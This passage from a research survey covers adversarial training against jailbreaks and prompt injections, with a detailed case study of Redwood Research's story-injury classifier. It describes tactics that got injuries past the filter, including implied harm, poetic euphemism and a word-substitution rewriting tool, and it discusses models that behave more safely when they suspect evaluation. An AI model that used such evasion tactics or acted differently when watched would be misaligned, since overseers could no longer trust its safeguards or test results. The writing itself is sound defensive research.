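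An altered activation may correspond to no real input, in which case a labeller has nothing to read. Liu and colleagues tested one method of this kind. It nearly eliminated harmful responses, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the models answered, from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. This may be because the models learned to be cautious in states they would never reach in use. Other settings might have done less damage.

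### Rewarding severe failures

An attacker that gets the same reward for every failure will look for the easiest ones to find, which are often borderline cases. Suppose it can find a borderline failure on 20% of attempts and a severe one on 0.5%. If every failure has a reward of 1, the average reward per attempt is 0.2 when searching for borderline failures and 0.005 when searching for severe ones. Raising the reward for a severe failure to 100 raises the second average to 0.5, so searching for severe failures becomes the better strategy.

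In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a severity threshold when they tested Anthropic's filters against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from the unprotected model. An attack counted as high-risk only if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

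The reward also determines what kind of failure the attacker finds. Paulus and colleagues argue against giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker can then win by making the defender write gibberish. In their method, the attacker wins on a harmful request if the defender complies, and on a harmless one if the defender avoids answering. This rewards the attacker for finding the two mistakes that matter for a safety filter or a model that should refuse harmful requests.

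### How often to retrain, and how much ordinary data to keep

If the defender stays the same for too long, the attacker may settle on one weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 86.3% of the attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic. When attacker and defender trained together, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. Conversely, a defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfect on that set but did worse on attacks from other sources.

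The judge and the source of the training examples can matter more than frequent updates to the attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested an attacker that learned the required format but did not get better at causing failures. The defender's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on attacks from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, another test set. Replacing the judge, which normally compared two responses, with one that scored each response separately raised the rates more, to 30.8% and 14.1%. Generating the training examples from the newest versions of both models, instead of from a running average of recent versions, raised them to 49.5% and 19.9%. A more adaptive attacker seems to be of limited use if the judge is unreliable or the training is unstable.

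Ordinary data prevents the defender from learning to refuse everything. Half of Liu and colleagues' starting prompts were harmless, and the attacker rewrote these too, to make them look suspicious. Training on the game alone still made the model worse at general conversation. The table shows the effect of this training on Qwen2.5 14B, with and without ordinary conversations added. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

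| Version of the model | Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Win rate in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Attacker and defender trained together | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| The same, with ordinary conversations added | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Adding ordinary data restored the quality of the answers but lost about a fifth of the safety improvement. If a failure would be catastrophic, a developer might accept worse answers to get the lower failure rate. Probably no single proportion of ordinary data is correct, so it makes sense to compare several mixtures that refuse harmless requests at the same rate.

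### Attackers and defenders trained together

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender, while Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, uses separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They compared both methods on two small models, and the table gives the attack success rates in percent. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine readable prompts against the target, and GCG is a form of gradient search. The HarmBench and DAN attacks were fixed in advance.

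| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

AdvGame did much better against readable attacks, including adaptive ones it had not trained on. It had no clear advantage against gradient search, which is consistent with its attacker writing only natural language. The DAN result for Llama shows that robustness can transfer well to most attacks and hardly at all to another. The trained Llama model also answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8% before training, although it improved slightly on a different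 test of harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues' own tests of Self-RedTeam against unseen attacks also gave uneven results. For Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Attacks planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

The largest published effort of this kind is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained with as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It specialises in *prompt injections*, instructions planted in a model's input to override those of its developer or user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the training in *GPT-Red* (2026). Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web, for the defender (the model under attack) and a harmful goal for the attacker. The attacker may change one part of what the defender will read, and can test and refine versions on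 the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks give invalid attacks a reward of zero. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place, and is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Both models are trained on the result, and the attacker faces many different defenders so that it does not learn to exploit only one model's quirks.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest benchmark for injections placed directly in a user's message, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's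 best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This may understate the model's vulnerability, because GPT-Red had finished training before it began generating attacks for GPT-5.6. It could refine individual attacks, but it had not trained at length against the new model. A newly trained attacker can succeed much more often than a familiar one. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to resist injections. The model withstood every attack based on standard templates, but failed 21.88% of the time against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

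OpenAI also uses trained attackers on products already in service. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one to find and fix weaknesses in a web-browsing agent before criminals exploit them. This approach suits the low-stakes setting from the first section, but not settings where a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

### Synthetic attacks for safety classifiers

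A developer can leave the main model unchanged and train a filter on synthetic attacks. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models generate training examples from the list, software varies the examples' form, and a large pool of harmless text reduces false positives.

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past this version, which checked requests and responses separately. In both, the harm was much easier to recognise when the request and response appeared together. They replaced both filters with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, and it needed no special training for this role. Adding more examples of a failure will not help much when the classifier's input lacks the information that identifies it, so a good retraining loop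 sometimes has to change the system as well as the data.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. The rate halved, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the old rate would have produced only about four attacks in 226,000 queries. A two-stage version that uses less compute had almost the same rate as the new system, with five in 569,000.

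The final system also uses the main model's internal activations to detect harm. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a single attack that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as the unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% that the first version refused. But experts using automated tools outside the bounty programme had broken the two-stage version on every question, so a lack of successful attacks also depends on who is attacking. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that adversarial training had improved that year but that attackers still routinely succeeded.

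### Model size, computation and unfamiliar attacks

Howe and colleagues tested classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and found that, without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similar results for language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

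Size does help once adversarial training begins. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, though more computation in total. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. The relationship is roughly

attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^s.

For every model size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41%. Larger models started from a better position, so defence might require less computation than attack at some greater size, but that is an extrapolation. An attack success rate of 2% is also far too high when failures are catastrophic.

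In transfer tests that varied one thing at a time, training against gradient search also protected models of every size against a weaker method of adding text to the end of an input. When the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more of it. When the text came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. The defense the models learned evidently depended on where the attack appeared.

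Training on several kinds of attack should make a model's robustness depend less on any one of them. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) observed that image classifiers trained on one attack were unreliable against others. They trained on a learned distribution of harmful changes to each image instead of the single worst change, and added a term to the objective that rewards variety in those changes.

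### Recognising the attack instead of avoiding the failure

A model can reduce its loss on adversarial examples by correcting the underlying mistake, or by learning to recognize attacks and behaving well only when it detects one. Both give the same results on further attacks of the same kind, but the second leaves the failure rate in deployment unchanged.

The failures of transfer above are consistent with this, though a model could also fail on a new attack because the attack is harder. Other evidence comes from models that behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that describing a harmful request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In some comparisons, changing the framing raised compliance by as much as 30 points. In *SayDo* (2026),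 which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This comparison is observational, and the difference may arise because more obvious hazards looked more like tests.

Reading a model's reasoning will not reliably reveal whether it has recognised an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise evaluations without mentioning them, and cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations gained in training can make models act more safely even when they say nothing about it. This evidence shows that recognition can change behaviour, but not that adversarial training caused the recognition. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after adversarial training, on both attacks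 and natural inputs that carry the same risk.

The usual reply is that better attacks remove the telltale signs. If the attacker keeps changing its methods and places its attacks in realistic tasks, as GPT-Red does, a rule for spotting attacks stops working and the model has to learn the correct behaviour. The reply can be made precise. Let f_A be the failure rate on attacks and f_R the failure rate on comparable real inputs. If the best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of each, can tell them apart with accuracy a, then

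|f_A − f_R| ≤ 2a − 1.

At an accuracy of 50%, which is guessing, the two failure rates must be equal. At 51% they can differ by up to two percentage points. This supports the reply where failures are common. But for a target of one in a billion, the bound is useful only if the attacks are almost perfectly indistinguishable from real inputs, and no test with a practical number of examples could establish that.

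Some real inputs may also be impossible to imitate. If a model misbehaves only after an event that has not happened yet, or on evidence nobody can forge, an attacker cannot produce the input, however often it retrains. Attacks on the model's internal activations might still expose such a failure, because they do not require constructing the input. Developers could also train the model to lower an estimated probability of failure, instead of training it only on failures a search has found.

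## Worked case: a filter for injuries in generated stories

Redwood Research's injury filter combined most of the methods described so far: enriched data, oversampling, a strict threshold and repeated attacks. The project began in August 2021 and aimed to produce a story generator that would never describe anyone getting injured but would still write about as well as before. Buck Shlegeris's *Redwood Research’s current project* (2021) describes a plan to train a classifier to filter a generator's output, then train a single generator that would not need the filter. The published results cover only the classifier. Surge AI, one of the companies that supplied labellers, gave the target as 99.999% reliability.

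### The task and the definition of injury

Each example, or *snippet*, consisted of a three-sentence prompt from a piece of fan fiction and a one-sentence completion. The generator proposed completions until the classifier had accepted one or rejected 100. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because non-experts can recognise them fairly easily and small models can do the task acceptably well.

The core rule covered any new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, but it needed many additions. Illness and death also counted. An injury already mentioned in the prompt counted if the completion revealed it to be worse than the prompt had suggested. The injury had to have started by the end of the completion, so a threat of future harm did not count. An outside account of the project, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, describes eight pages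 of clarifications for labellers. Some were needed because of fan fiction, such as the rule that allowed harm to skeletons and zombies but not to vampires.

### Enriched stories and repeated injuries

The generator was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on stories from the website fanfiction.net. They used the first part of an alphabetical archive, so most of the stories were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Shlegeris reported that when prompted for a character's name, the generator gave "Alex" about 70% of the time. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, discussed the mistake with Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said the test stories might contain only a narrow range of injuries, and that a filter might reduce the quality of the stories less if the generator wrote poorly to begin with.

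The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text. Since few random passages contain injuries, the researchers wrote search rules to find more. One rule matched passages containing the word "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword", but no food such as "bread". They replaced the last sentence of each matching passage with one from the generator, and people labelled the result. Of the resulting 166,210 training snippets, 10% were injurious, compared with 2.4% of the 100,033 snippets in a test set built without these rules.

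The researchers trained the classifier in a single pass through the data, with each injurious snippet appearing up to five times. Labellers could answer "Unsure", and the researchers treated those snippets as injurious to make the classifier more cautious. For each version of the classifier, they trained 25 models with different learning rates and random seeds. They kept the one that missed the fewest injuries under a fixed limit on how far the filter could change the generator's output.

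### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury. Partway through, the researchers replaced the classifier with one trained on some of the attacks submitted so far. Labellers marked only 46% of the resulting training snippets as injurious, which suggests many attacks were already near the edge of the definition.

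In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the human attacks, changing names and details but not the main events. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and continued until they had five to ten for each original. People still had to check each paraphrase for an injury, and only 21% contained one, but checking a snippet takes much less time than writing it.

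For the third round, the researchers built a rewriting tool. Contractors began with an injurious snippet and edited it until the score fell below 5%. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

In one example from the paper, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The snippet began with a character who expected to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building. After several rounds of substitutions, the sentence was barely grammatical and described mummified bodies in a maze and a wanderer smuggling something to the border.

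Surge AI reported that euphemisms and double negatives did not get injuries past the filter, but two other tactics did. Writers could imply an injury by saying that something had to happen to prevent it, and then that it had not happened. For example, Jackie must press a button before the timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. Writers could also use poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood.

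| Source of data | Training snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers: a baseline on the enriched stories alone, and another after adding each round of attacks. They removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so all four trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. This let them separate the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of having more data. About 11% of the last classifier's training data came from attacks.

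### How low the threshold could go

The researchers wanted the strictest threshold that would not make the stories noticeably worse. They showed contractors pairs of unfiltered completions for the same prompt and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win. They used these judgements to estimate, for any classifier and threshold, how often a filtered completion would beat an unfiltered one. A win rate of 50% meant no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

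The resulting threshold was about 0.0018, so the filter rejected any completion that the classifier scored as having more than about a 1 in 550 chance of containing an injury. To check the estimate, contractors compared filtered and unfiltered completions for 5,000 new prompts.

| Classifier | Threshold | Quality (50% = no loss) | Harmless test snippets rejected | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
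| Baseline | 0.00174 | 49.3% | 25.5% | 2 |
| With manual attacks | 0.00208 | 49.6% | 27.0% | 3 |
| With paraphrases added | 0.00174 | 49.2% | 27.8% | 2 |
| With tool rewrites added | 0.0018 | 49.4% | 24.5% | 2 |

The last classifier had a false positive rate of about 25%, so it rejected roughly ten harmless snippets for every injury it caught. An earlier version rejected a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck. These mistakes did little harm because the generator could always propose another sentence, and most stories can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect less room for caution in a task that has to reach a particular result.

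The choice of prompts also meant that a filter could be cautious with little loss of average quality. Shlegeris had noted that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction passages were at all likely to lead to an injury. A filter has little to do on the rest, so a good average is weak evidence of how well it handles a fight scene. When Astral Codex Ten tried a public version of the system on a story about a nuclear bomb, the only completion shown that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time, which contained no injuries but did not continue the story.

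### The cost ratio behind the threshold

Under Elkan's cost rule, a threshold of 0.0018 is right for someone who considers a missed injury c times as bad as a false alarm, where

c = (1 − 0.0018)/0.0018 ≈ 555.

This assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 18 in 10,000 snippets with a score of 0.0018 really do contain an injury. But the classifier saw injurious snippets up to five times as often as they occurred in its training data. Dividing the odds by five gives

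0.0018/0.9982 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.00036,

which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 2,800:1. The search rules had also raised the share of injuries from 2.4% to 10%, multiplying the odds by about another 4.4. Correcting for that too would bring the ratio to about 12,000:1, but only if the rules had changed the number of injuries and not the kinds. They favoured injuries with obvious signs, such as swords, so the last figure is rough at best.

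All three ratios depend on calibration, which there are good reasons to doubt. Shlegeris described an early version of the classifier as extremely uncalibrated, with a score of 10% corresponding to a much lower real chance of injury. If that was still true of the later versions, the real ratio was higher. On adversarial snippets, the classifier made the opposite error, giving low scores to text that people considered injurious. The adversarial training data also makes the odds correction unreliable. Each classifier scored only two or three of the injuries in the test set below its threshold, far too few to check calibration in that range.

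The researchers lowered the threshold until quality was about to suffer, which produced the ratio of 555 or 2,800. The ratio therefore reflects how cautious the filter could be on this task without hurting quality, not how bad the researchers considered an injury to be.

### Attacks took twice as long

To measure robustness, contractors attacked the finished classifiers. Each day, the researchers assigned each contractor a random classifier without saying which one. An attack now had to score below the filter's real threshold of about 0.0018, a much harder target than the 5% in the training rounds. Other contractors then checked that each successful snippet was injurious. The table shows the average number of minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

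| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without it | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The improvement is statistically clear but modest in practice. In eight hours with the tool, a contractor would find about 18 failures in the last classifier, compared with about 37 in the baseline.

The last classifier withstood most of the attacks that contractors had designed for the earlier ones. Attacks that succeeded against it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not removed.

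The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The worst attack on the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the last classifier only implied that someone's father had died. One person's ratings of ten snippets per classifier are weak evidence, though, and severity also depends on what the attackers were trying to write.

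A misunderstanding with the vendor made borderline cases even more common. Labellers of the test data could not answer "Unsure", so they had to choose yes or no and labelled many doubtful snippets as injuries.

### Ordinary stories showed no improvement

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The baseline and the last classifier each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the last version of the filtered generator had a failure rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a wide margin of error.

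The individual misses are more informative than the totals. The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. In it, a character who hopes not to die forgotten sighs, "Not like Alex." The three earlier classifiers missed this snippet. The last one caught it but missed a remark that someone hadn't looked so good the last time the speaker saw him, which could mean he had been injured, ill or drunk. That may be a small improvement, but one snippet is not enough evidence to establish it.

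Ziegler told Filan that in hindsight the lack of improvement was not very surprising. Adversarial snippets look very different from ordinary ones, so learning to reject them doesn't necessarily help with the rare injuries in ordinary text. Still, replacing a ninth of the ordinary data with adversarial snippets did no visible harm, which is somewhat encouraging.

### Oversampling and custom losses

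The project also tried oversampling. In a preliminary experiment, repeating injurious snippets up to five times improved the classifier, but the gain was not statistically significant. Later, the researchers worried that the large set of ordinary stories would outweigh the human-written attacks, so they repeated the attacks three to five times as well. Together, the two kinds of repetition meant that a single snippet could appear up to 25 times in training. This seemed to have almost no effect on performance, though they did not measure it rigorously.

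The fading effect of importance weights that Byrd and Lipton observed probably doesn't explain this, because the classifier trained for only one pass and never fitted its adversarial data.

A more likely explanation is that the researchers chose the threshold afterwards to preserve quality, which cancels most of the increase in scores that oversampling causes. The classifier may also have been too weak to learn more from repetition. If a model cannot work out that Jackie's legs are under the crate when the timer runs out, showing it the same sentence 25 times will teach it little about other timers. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about oversampling in larger models, or by factors much greater than five.

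The researchers also tried changing the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. Raising an injurious snippet's score from 1% to 2% reduces this loss by ln 2, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. With a threshold of 2%, only the first change affects the filter's decision, because the filter already rejects a snippet that scores 50%. The researchers designed several losses that concentrated on scores near the threshold and penalised missed injuries more heavily. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the ones trained with cross-entropy.

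### An automated attacker that failed

A language model that wrote successful attacks would have saved a lot of human work, but training one requires a reward for fooling the classifier, and no program could tell whether a snippet contained an injury. So the researchers trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacking model when the classifiers disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier rejected a harmless snippet, but the researchers wanted to find injuries that a classifier accepted. The attacking model also kept producing similar snippets.

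Ziegler and colleagues gave a general reason to expect that a trained attacker would struggle to find failures reliably. If the attacker could recognise injuries better than the classifier, developers could use that knowledge to build a better classifier. Filan objected that a trained attacker can still help by choosing which snippets people should label, since those labels add information that neither model had. Ziegler agreed that the argument was a little overstated, but still thought that an attacker built from the same base model, without much extra data, should not be able to produce failures reliably.

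Shlegeris had made a related point about any easy method of finding likely errors, such as a second model that often flags injuries the main classifier misses. Labelling those snippets will help, but so would running the second model alongside the first in deployment. He made an exception for labelling snippets that the classifier only just accepts. If the scores are calibrated, snippets rated 99.1% safe contain injuries nine times as often as those rated 99.9% safe.

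The researchers tried labelling snippets on which several classifiers disagreed, a form of active learning. According to Ziegler, this method needed fewer labels for the same benefit, but they left it out of the paper because the improvement was too small to be noteworthy.

### The September 2022 reassessment

In September 2022 Ziegler, posting as dmz, published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which said that Redwood's first blog post about the results had been too positive in tone. The project had aimed for a system with no failures that anyone could find, and it fell well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate or eliminated the worst ones. But Ziegler did not regard the project as good evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because poor choices in the training process could explain the results.

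The post reported a new, clear-cut failure. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, used the rewriting tool to produce a gentle romantic scene followed by a completion that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The sentence then turns into a string of phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which is below the threshold. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The paper contains a close variant in which a man's heart explodes, so the two are probably not independent discoveries. That variant took a researcher about an hour.

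Astral Codex Ten printed several more failures of this kind, including one in which the narrator stabs a man in the face (0.03%). Many open tenderly, describe extreme violence in a few words and then switch to an unrelated genre. The blog attributes the failures to the surrounding text, which gives the classifier many other ways to categorise the passage. This explanation fits the examples, but nobody appears to have tested it.

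The contractors' average of 26 minutes is therefore an incomplete measure of how hard failures are to find. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, but a determined researcher with the same tool needed only somewhat longer to find a glaring one. The tool may even be more useful for finding glaring failures than borderline ones, because Thomas's example took several rounds of word-by-word substitution, which would be very slow by hand.

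A second follow-up result was that, with the threshold set at 0.5 instead of 0.0018, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless. Yet labellers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as positive. (The paper gives 62%; the higher figure may include the "Unsure" answers.) Ziegler attributed the classifier's failure to the use of small models, which could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

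The low threshold may explain why attacks came to take twice as long. The classifier rejects any rewrite it scores above 0.18%. It could therefore learn to give 1% to any snippet with the strange wording that the tool tends to produce, and so reject the snippet while still rating it 99% likely to be harmless. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognising such signs. If so, the classifier had become more likely to reject one style of attack but little better at recognising injuries.

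### Failures of competence and failures of intent

Ziegler also concluded that the task poorly represented the problem that had motivated it. Redwood's main concern was a capable AI system that deliberately does something catastrophic, such as hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false data. The injury classifier usually failed because it did not understand the story. Even a model that was "trying its best" would make such mistakes. A larger model would make fewer of them, but researchers would learn little about how to control a model's aims.

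The team had seen this difficulty from the start. The 2021 plan did not count a missed injury as a failure if the generator had not understood it either. Shlegeris tested the generator's understanding by having it continue the story. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion says that a few of them were successful. Smaller models continued as though nothing bad had happened to Fil, so Shlegeris did not count the classifier's miss as a failure. He was unsure how often a model would have to mention the injury to show that it had understood. In the paper, every injury that the classifier accepted counted as a failure, whether or not the generator had understood it.

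The distinction matters less to someone who wants a safe product, because an accidental catastrophe does as much harm as a deliberate one. Shlegeris himself saw a case for training a classifier to reject whatever it does not understand. But a test in which most failures are misunderstandings mainly measures reading comprehension, so it is less useful for learning how to prevent deliberate catastrophes.

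### Proposed fixes

Several of the fixes in Ziegler's post concern the attackers' incentives. The researchers had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the snippet, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury faint. In one typical example, a speaker says she thought she would "give it a go" after watching someone slit a throat the day before. Rewarding severity would have produced better training data. Surge AI's *How would a language model save Princess Peach?* raises the related problem that a bonus for every successful example encourages attackers to reuse simple tricks instead of looking for new ones.

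More frequent retraining would have countered that habit. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so a trick that worked once usually kept working. With many small batches, the classifier would have learned each trick soon after it appeared. Ziegler also hoped that frequent retraining would force contractors to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, adversarial data overtook ordinary data only after several rounds, which gives some support to retraining more often.

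In his interview with Filan, Ziegler proposed judging the system by a narrow definition of failure that covered only unmistakable injuries, and labelling the training data with a broader one so that the classifier would also learn to reject doubtful cases. The project had used the same broad definition for both, which left no margin between what the classifier was trained to reject and what counted as a failure.

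Ziegler would have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the generator itself instead of a filter, so that failures would depend on competence. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it could write such a description only by chance. A model able to write one would presumably understand injuries well enough to learn to avoid them. Ziegler said it remained to be seen whether things would work out so neatly.

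Redwood did not make these changes on the story task. When a reader, Rubi Hudson, asked why the project was ending when the team had so many ideas for improving it, Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, one task he suggested was deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A program can check the answer instantly, so researchers could test how often to retrain, or whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, without waiting for human labels.

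Redwood also wanted to study *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the attacker can describe a situation where the model would fail, or alter the model's internal activations, instead of producing a real input. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that the organisation's theoretical work on this idea did not lead to anything.

### Readers' replies

Some readers thought the reassessment was too harsh. Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that an unfinished task is not necessarily a failed one, and suggested using the classifier to train a generator that avoids violence, as in the original plan. Another reader, aog, pointed to a method from Meta that applies a classifier after every word to steer the generator away from an injury before it finishes the sentence. Oliver Habryka later called the project reasonable and praised Redwood for correcting its earlier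 claims in public.

The main disagreement in the comments was over whether a better classifier would have solved the problem. Quintin Pope gave the exploding-eyes example to GPT-3. It answered wrongly when asked directly whether the text contained violence, but found the injury when prompted to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had designed the example to fool a different model. He argued that the important question is how easily someone can find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools.

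Pope answered that GPT-3 had made the same mistake as Redwood's classifier until it reasoned in steps, so the reasoning seemed to help. He acknowledged that the rewriting tool would be hard to apply, because it needs a continuous score and a reasoning model gives a yes or no. He suggested running the model several times and rejecting a story if enough of the answers reported violence. Sam Marks suggested letting the model write out its reasoning, then training a classifier on the story and the reasoning together, which would give the tool a continuous score again. Nobody in the discussion reported attacking either version.

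## Measuring the remaining failure rate by random sampling

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system on random inputs from the deployment distribution and count the failures. For the injury filter, this method found two misses before adversarial training and two after. Counts this small are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, and showing that a rate is very low requires labeling more trials than most developers can manage.

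### A clean test and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This equals 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate when n independent trials produce no failures. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

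A system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing the test, but that doesn't mean a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

Good systems often fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 30 times lower than the target. A test with failures can still give an upper bound on the rate, but the bound rises to 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

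Retraining and retesting a system after each failed test gives it more chances to pass by luck. A system whose true failure rate equals the target passes about one test in 20, so over 14 attempts it has a better than even chance of passing at least once, even if retraining doesn't lower its failure rate. The trials also have to be independent. A million completions of 1,000 prompts provide much less information than one completion for each of a million prompts, because a rare kind of dangerous prompt may be missing from the thousand.

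### Exact intervals for small counts

The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work for small counts. For two misses among 2,447 injuries, it runs from −0.03% to 0.20%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low.

An *exact binomial interval* avoids this by including only the rates that could plausibly have produced the count. Its lower limit is the rate at which two or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would occur that rarely. For the injury filter, this gives a false negative rate between about 0.01% and 0.30%, a thirtyfold range. The classifier with three misses has an interval of 0.03% to 0.36%, so the test cannot show which of the two has the lower rate.

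### The failure rate of the filtered generator

Readers of the stories care what share of released sentences contain an injury. The last classifier accepted about 73,700 of the 100,033 test snippets, and two of the accepted snippets were injurious, which suggests a failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Ziegler and colleagues did not use this ratio because it gives too little weight to difficult prompts.

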